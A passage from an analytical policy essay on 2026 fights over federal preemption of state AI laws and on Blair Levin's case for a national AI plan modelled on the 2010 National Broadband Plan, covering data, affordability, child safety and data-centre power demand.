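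The attorneys general, from both parties, replied that this was beyond the FCC's authority. They seem to be right, because Congress wrote Section 253 to let new phone companies into the market, and a law about AI in hiring doesn't stop anyone from selling phone service.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a similar theory, asking for comments on a statement that federal regulation would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

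### Colorado gives way before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. This was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had asked a court to strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

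Both sides then asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. On May 14 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements.

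The administration thus got part of what it wanted without winning a ruling. Lawfare had described this possibility, in which states remain free to pass AI laws but federal pressure discourages them from doing so. It is unclear how much the pressure mattered in Colorado, where efforts to amend the law had begun before xAI sued.

### The state laws that remain

Six months after the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI, as the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the California law and Colorado's replacement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the details for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives those for Illinois.

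| Law | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
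| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies tell people when automated systems help decide on matters such as jobs, loans or insurance | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Thierer's worry about small companies doesn't really apply to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover only large developers. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a company that reports every one within 72 hours should satisfy both. His argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions.

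In March 2026, Levin predicted that Trump's attempt to preempt the states would fail because it was "clearly unconstitutional". In his earlier conversation with Thierer, he had said only that he wasn't sure the order had any legal standing. His prediction has held so far. The main state laws on advanced AI remain in place, and by the end of November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory appeared to have led to a court ruling.

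Levin's reason remains untested, though. In Colorado the Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). A court could have accepted that argument without deciding whether a president can preempt state law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the task force could still defeat a badly drafted state law on ordinary constitutional grounds, but it expects the best-known state safety laws to survive a claim that they interfere with interstate commerce.

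### What Congress might do

Congress could preempt state laws on much firmer legal ground but has not agreed on how. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

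In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is closer to the 1996 model. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas that it would regulate: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and make rules for businesses that use AI. This would meet Levin's objection, because federal rules would replace the state rules that Congress blocked.

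Thierer had doubted that a single Democrat in Congress would vote for any AI preemption. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Democrats among the bill's six sponsors, though the bill hasn't come to a vote.

Levin says the country has no federal privacy law partly because of disputes over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. The same dispute has arisen over AI. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. As a ceiling, that rule would replace the deadlines in both California and New York. As a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but let New York keep its stricter 72-hour one.

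In November, Trahan called for a federal floor. A floor would be harder to apply to audits than to deadlines. If a state required a yearly audit by a firm the developer chose, and Congress required one every two years by a firm the government chose, someone would have to decide which rule protected the public more.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the chances that it will pass a federal floor for AI rules. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the president, who wants light regulation, could veto any bill.

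## What would a national AI plan modelled on the Broadband Plan contain?

Levin thinks the United States needs an AI plan comparable to the National Broadband Plan. He told Fierce Network that the 1996 Act and the broadband plan both reflected a bipartisan wish for "faster, better, cheaper communications", and that AI needs a similar consensus. The broadband plan was a set of nonbinding recommendations.

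### Writing the 2010 plan

In February 2009 Congress gave the FCC a year to plan how all Americans could get affordable broadband and how the country could use it for health care, education and public safety. Levin recalls in the Benton Institute's *The National Broadband Plan at 10* (2020) that he arrived in June and didn't finish hiring until early August. He came to see the deadline as a blessing because good people were willing to join when they knew the job would end, and other parts of the government sent their views sooner.

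Levin says 250 people worked on the plan, but in the Technology Policy Institute's *Looking Back on Ten Years of the National Broadband Plan* (2020) he said he hired a team of 70. The larger number probably includes existing FCC staff.

The Broadband Plan team started with three questions: how to get networks everywhere, how to get everyone to use them, and how to use them to improve public services. It held 36 workshops and nine hearings outside Washington. It published its understanding of the facts so that people could correct it, and later published the options it was considering. Techdirt's *The 2010 U.S. ‘Broadband Plan’ Was A Colossal Dud* (2022) reports about 23,000 comments from more than 700 parties. Levin says this process saved the team from more mistakes than he can remember.

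Levin also asked what the biggest problem would be in ten years if the government did nothing. He compares acting early to fixing a pothole before anyone drives over it. In 2009, wireless companies were due to get only about 50 megahertz of new spectrum and would soon need far more. Universal service, the policy that everyone should have affordable access to communications, still subsidized telephone calls. Levin points out that politicians get no credit for preventing a crisis, so planners have to go looking for such problems.

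### Targets and results

The finished plan had 360 pages and 208 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Broadband Plan* (2010). About half were for the FCC itself. The FCC reported that nearly 100 million Americans had no broadband at home at the time and 14 million could not get it.

The Broadband Plan's best-known goal was for 100 million homes to have affordable access by 2020 to download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 50. By Levin's figures, the average wired download speed rose from 4.1 megabits per second in 2009 to 96.25 in 2018. The goal also depended on upload speeds and affordability, so these figures don't settle whether the country met it. A commentary in the Benton Institute's *Did the National Broadband Plan spur innovation?* called success on the 100-megabit target "a foregone conclusion". A critic in the Benton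 Institute's *10 Years Of U.S. Broadband Policy Has Been A Colossal Failure* (2020) thought the FCC had met none of the plan's six goals.

Most of those goals were too vague to check. IP Carrier's *Did the U.S. National Broadband Plan Succeed, or Not?* (2020) finds only two with numbers, the one for homes and another for gigabit connections to places such as schools and hospitals. Levin had doubts about the goals chapter but knew members of Congress liked targets. He added a footnote quoting *Henry IV*, in which one rebel boasts that he can call up spirits and another asks whether they will come.

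Levin considers spectrum the plan's clearest success. Its most important proposal was the incentive auction, in which television broadcasters gave up airwaves for money and wireless companies bought them. The idea wasn't new, but Levin says nobody took it seriously until his team promoted it, and Congress still had to authorize it. The FCC also moved universal service money from telephone calls to broadband. In both cases the government did roughly what the plan had recommended, so the plan probably deserves a good deal of credit.

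The Broadband Plan influenced internet speeds less directly. Levin's team asked researchers at Columbia University to study what networks companies planned to build. For the first time since the commercial internet began, no national provider was planning a better network. Wall Street had decided that Verizon's fiber service would not pay off, so its rivals felt little pressure to upgrade. Conversations about this problem led to Google Fiber, which sold gigabit service in a limited number of cities. The established companies first dismissed such speeds as "bragging rights", then sped up their own upgrades. Levin calls Google Fiber a flawed business model but a policy success.

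Similarly, a Comcast executive decided the company should do more after hearing a talk by John Horrigan, the plan's expert on why people don't subscribe. This led to Internet Essentials, a program for low-income households that Levin says brought 8 million Americans online. Neither program was among the plan's recommendations. Levin credits the companies and says he doesn't know whether the faster networks would have come anyway.

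Overall, Levin considers the record mixed. In 2020 he estimated that Americans who could get broadband but hadn't subscribed outnumbered those who couldn't get it by about three to one, yet the government spent far less on the larger group. He was also disappointed that faster connections had not done more for health care and education.

### Levin's agenda for AI

Levin gave the fullest version of his AI agenda in his March 2026 interview with the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. The agenda starts with data, which he calls "job number one" for the FCC. In 2009 the government began funding broadband projects before it had a plan, and wrote the plan before it had a good map of who lacked service. Levin regrets that he didn't do more to fix this. He wants the FCC to become as trusted a source on the information economy as the Bureau of Labor Statistics is on jobs, and to publish new figures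 weekly or even daily. He argues that policymakers make bets as large as investors' billion-dollar bets and need equally good information.

Levin doesn't list the statistics he wants. Useful ones might include how much traffic AI adds to networks and how many households can't afford a connection. Companies would probably resist, as they did with broadband, because collecting data costs money and some of it would help their competitors.

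Next, Levin would have the FCC open a series of inquiries, starting with the networks AI needs. He says he doesn't know how AI will change them. Carriers take chatbot requests to data centers and bring back the responses, but AI has raised the value of companies like Google and Microsoft far more than that of the carriers. In January 2026, Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that it was still unclear whether AI would bring carriers any new revenue. He also suspected that most consumers already had enough speed. If so, an AI plan could focus less on home download speeds than the 2010 plan did.

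Affordability may matter more. Levin says people can't use AI without the necessary skills and a decent connection they can afford. Horrigan has estimated that cuts to Medicaid and food aid will leave about five million more Americans struggling to keep their broadband. Levin expects Congress to bring back something like the Affordable Connectivity Program, a lapsed federal subsidy for internet bills, but not until about 2029. He would also ask what schools, libraries and clinics need, since the 1996 Act extended universal service to them.

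The cybersecurity inquiry has the strongest case for urgency. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate committee that AI's biggest threat to telecommunications was to cybersecurity. He cited the Salt Typhoon intrusions into phone companies' networks and criticized the FCC for weakening its security requirements just as AI was becoming more useful to attackers.

### Children and AI

Levin deeply regrets that the 2010 plan did not consider how the internet might harm children. Almost everyone then thought of broadband as good, so the plan focused mostly on getting more people to use it. Levin partly excuses himself because the psychologist Jonathan Haidt dates the first clear signs of harm to about 2012. But the country had long had rules to protect children from broadcasters, and Levin thinks a more visionary planner would have foreseen the problem. He fears AI will make the harm much worse, for instance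 through chatbots that encourage children to do harmful things.

In the a16z conversation, Levin put protecting children first, ahead of infrastructure and a new agency, but a few months later he put data first. The two priorities support each other, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. Levin acknowledges that Haidt has critics, and Mitchell told him that some of Haidt's science appears to be wrong. An inquiry could require chatbot companies to disclose how long minors use their products and how often conversations turn to self-harm.

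Waiting for conclusive evidence also has a downside. Levin finds it sad that private lawyers in a California trial, rather than public officials, are trying to remedy the damage from social media. He wrote in 2020 that any new broadband plan would have to be "much more regulatory" than his own.

### Power for data centers

Levin told Thierer that investors seem willing to pay for all the data centers the industry wants, so an AI plan needn't focus much on funding. The problem is electricity. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, discussed power supply and the grid as the "gating factor" for data centers in an interview with the law firm Mintz (2026).

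The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* forecasts that data centers will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. In some places demand already exceeds supply, so companies are delaying projects or installing their own gas generators. Data centers can also make the grid less stable. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 of them to disconnect at once, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent wider outages.

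Levin thinks the public sees AI as a bad deal, in which a few people in Silicon Valley get rich while everyone else pays more for power and water and their children can't find work. He pointed to power prices in New Jersey. TBPN Digest's *How AI data centers are reshaping electricity prices and energy politics* (2026) links a rise of roughly 20 percent in residential rates there to growing demand from data centers and to faults in the auctions that secure power for the grid. Josh Levi, who founded the industry's Data Center Coalition, told Axios (2025) that critics were unfairly singling out data centers. Some utilities expect data centers to lower prices over time.

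A new data center can raise or lower the price of electricity, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power plants and lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents for each. A data center then buys another 250 million. If the utility has capacity to spare, the same costs are spread over more sales and the price can fall to 8 cents. If it needs new plants and lines costing $50 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents unless the data center pays for them. Levin's complaint is therefore strongest where the grid has no spare capacity and regulators let utilities charge households for the expansion.

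Levin's figures on public opinion are less reliable than his general point. He told Fierce Network that 85 percent of the public dislikes the deal AI offers, but he named no survey. In January he had said that about 80 percent of Americans were unexcited or scared about AI, which is a different claim. Bravia Capital's *Power, Not Compute, Is the Binding Constraint in AI Infrastructure* cites a survey in which 43 percent blamed data centers for rising power bills, a large share but only about half of his 85 percent.

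Levin thinks distrust of technology companies would make an AI plan harder to write than the broadband plan. He doubts that any technology leader today has the kind of respect Steve Jobs had when he died in 2011, when Occupy Wall Street protesters put up a small memorial to him. He blames the companies for deciding that they needed only the president's support and could stop trying to persuade everyone else.

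Levin also says China is "absolutely killing us" in clean energy, while the Trump administration blocks wind and solar projects already under way. He gave no figures for China, but the American record supports his complaint about slow building. US power demand has grown by only about 2.1 percent a year since 2020, after 15 nearly flat years, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI future will be powered by private capital* (2026), and even that growth is straining the grid. These figures don't show how far ahead China is, and a country with plenty of electricity still needs advanced chips to lead in AI.

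The FCC could do little about any of this because it doesn't regulate electricity. A national AI plan would have to involve energy regulators, state utility commissions and probably Congress, so Levin's list of FCC inquiries could be only part of it.

### The plan the country already has

Fierce Network's interviewer complained that the country had no plan for the networks, energy and water AI needs, and Levin largely agreed. But the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. It covers some of the same topics, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

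| | National Broadband Plan | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by | Congress, February 2009 | President Trump, January 2025 |
| Published | March 2010 | July 2025 |
| Public comments | About 23,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Length | 360 pages | 28 pages |
| Main themes | Access, adoption, public services | Innovation, infrastructure, global influence |

Both teams worked quickly, and both started with a goal that someone else had set. Congress wanted broadband for everyone, while Trump wanted to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Levin said in March 2026 that he too would like the United States to lead in AI, but didn't know what Trump meant by it. The clearest difference in method is that Levin's team debated its facts and options in public before deciding. The Brookings reviews mention comments on the Action Plan but no similar debate.

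The Action Plan addresses what Levin sees as the main constraint. Mark Muro of Brookings writes that it deals aggressively with energy, permits and data centers, but objects that it treats environmental rules only as obstacles. The plan also calls for sharing information about cyber threats and testing advanced models for national security risks. None of the 14 reviews mentions help with the cost of broadband or protection for children who use chatbots. Levin would probably see these as the largest gaps.

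The reviewers also doubt that the government can carry out the plan. The plan gives the National Science Foundation a long list of jobs, including new research labs and wider access to computing power. Raj Korpan points out that the administration has canceled more than 1,600 of the foundation's grants. Stephanie Pell questions whether other agencies can keep the staff they need.

### Would anyone carry it out?

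Levin had similar worries about his own plan. In April 2013 he said the FCC was becoming "more of a political institution and less an expert agency", Telecompetitor reported. He thought it was too busy praising itself to adjust its programs. He cited a survey in which 69 percent of small rural phone companies had canceled or postponed investments because they didn't know how the changes to universal service, one of the plan's successes, would affect them. A year later, Levin (2014) concluded that "the execution of a plan is more important than the plan itself".

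The worst failure was over how to pay for universal service. The money comes from a percentage charge on carriers' long-distance revenue. As that revenue shrinks, the percentage has to rise to bring in the same amount. It rose from 15.3 percent in 2010 to 21.2 percent in early 2020, so the charge on $20 of long-distance service went from $3.06 to $4.24. The FCC could have started to change this but, in Levin's word, "punted". When Telecompetitor asked what he would do instead, he said the agency should gather ideas and open a proceeding. That doesn't help much if nobody will then make an unpopular choice.

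Other proposals had no institution clearly responsible for them. For example, the team wanted the Labor Department to build a website showing people which local jobs they qualified for and which classes could lead to better ones. Levin says ideas like this need an institution whose success depends on carrying them out. An AI plan would therefore assign each recommendation to a particular agency, with a deadline and a published measure of progress. If the plan called for connecting data centers to the grid faster, an energy regulator could report the average wait every three months.

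An AI plan might also persuade companies to act, as the broadband plan did with Google and Comcast. That worked partly because both stood to gain from more people using the internet. A company that wants a data center approved could likewise decide to pay for its own power plant. Companies are less likely to protect children voluntarily, given the race to the bottom on safety that Levin and Wheeler expect. A recommendation on protecting children would probably achieve little until Congress or a regulator made it a rule.
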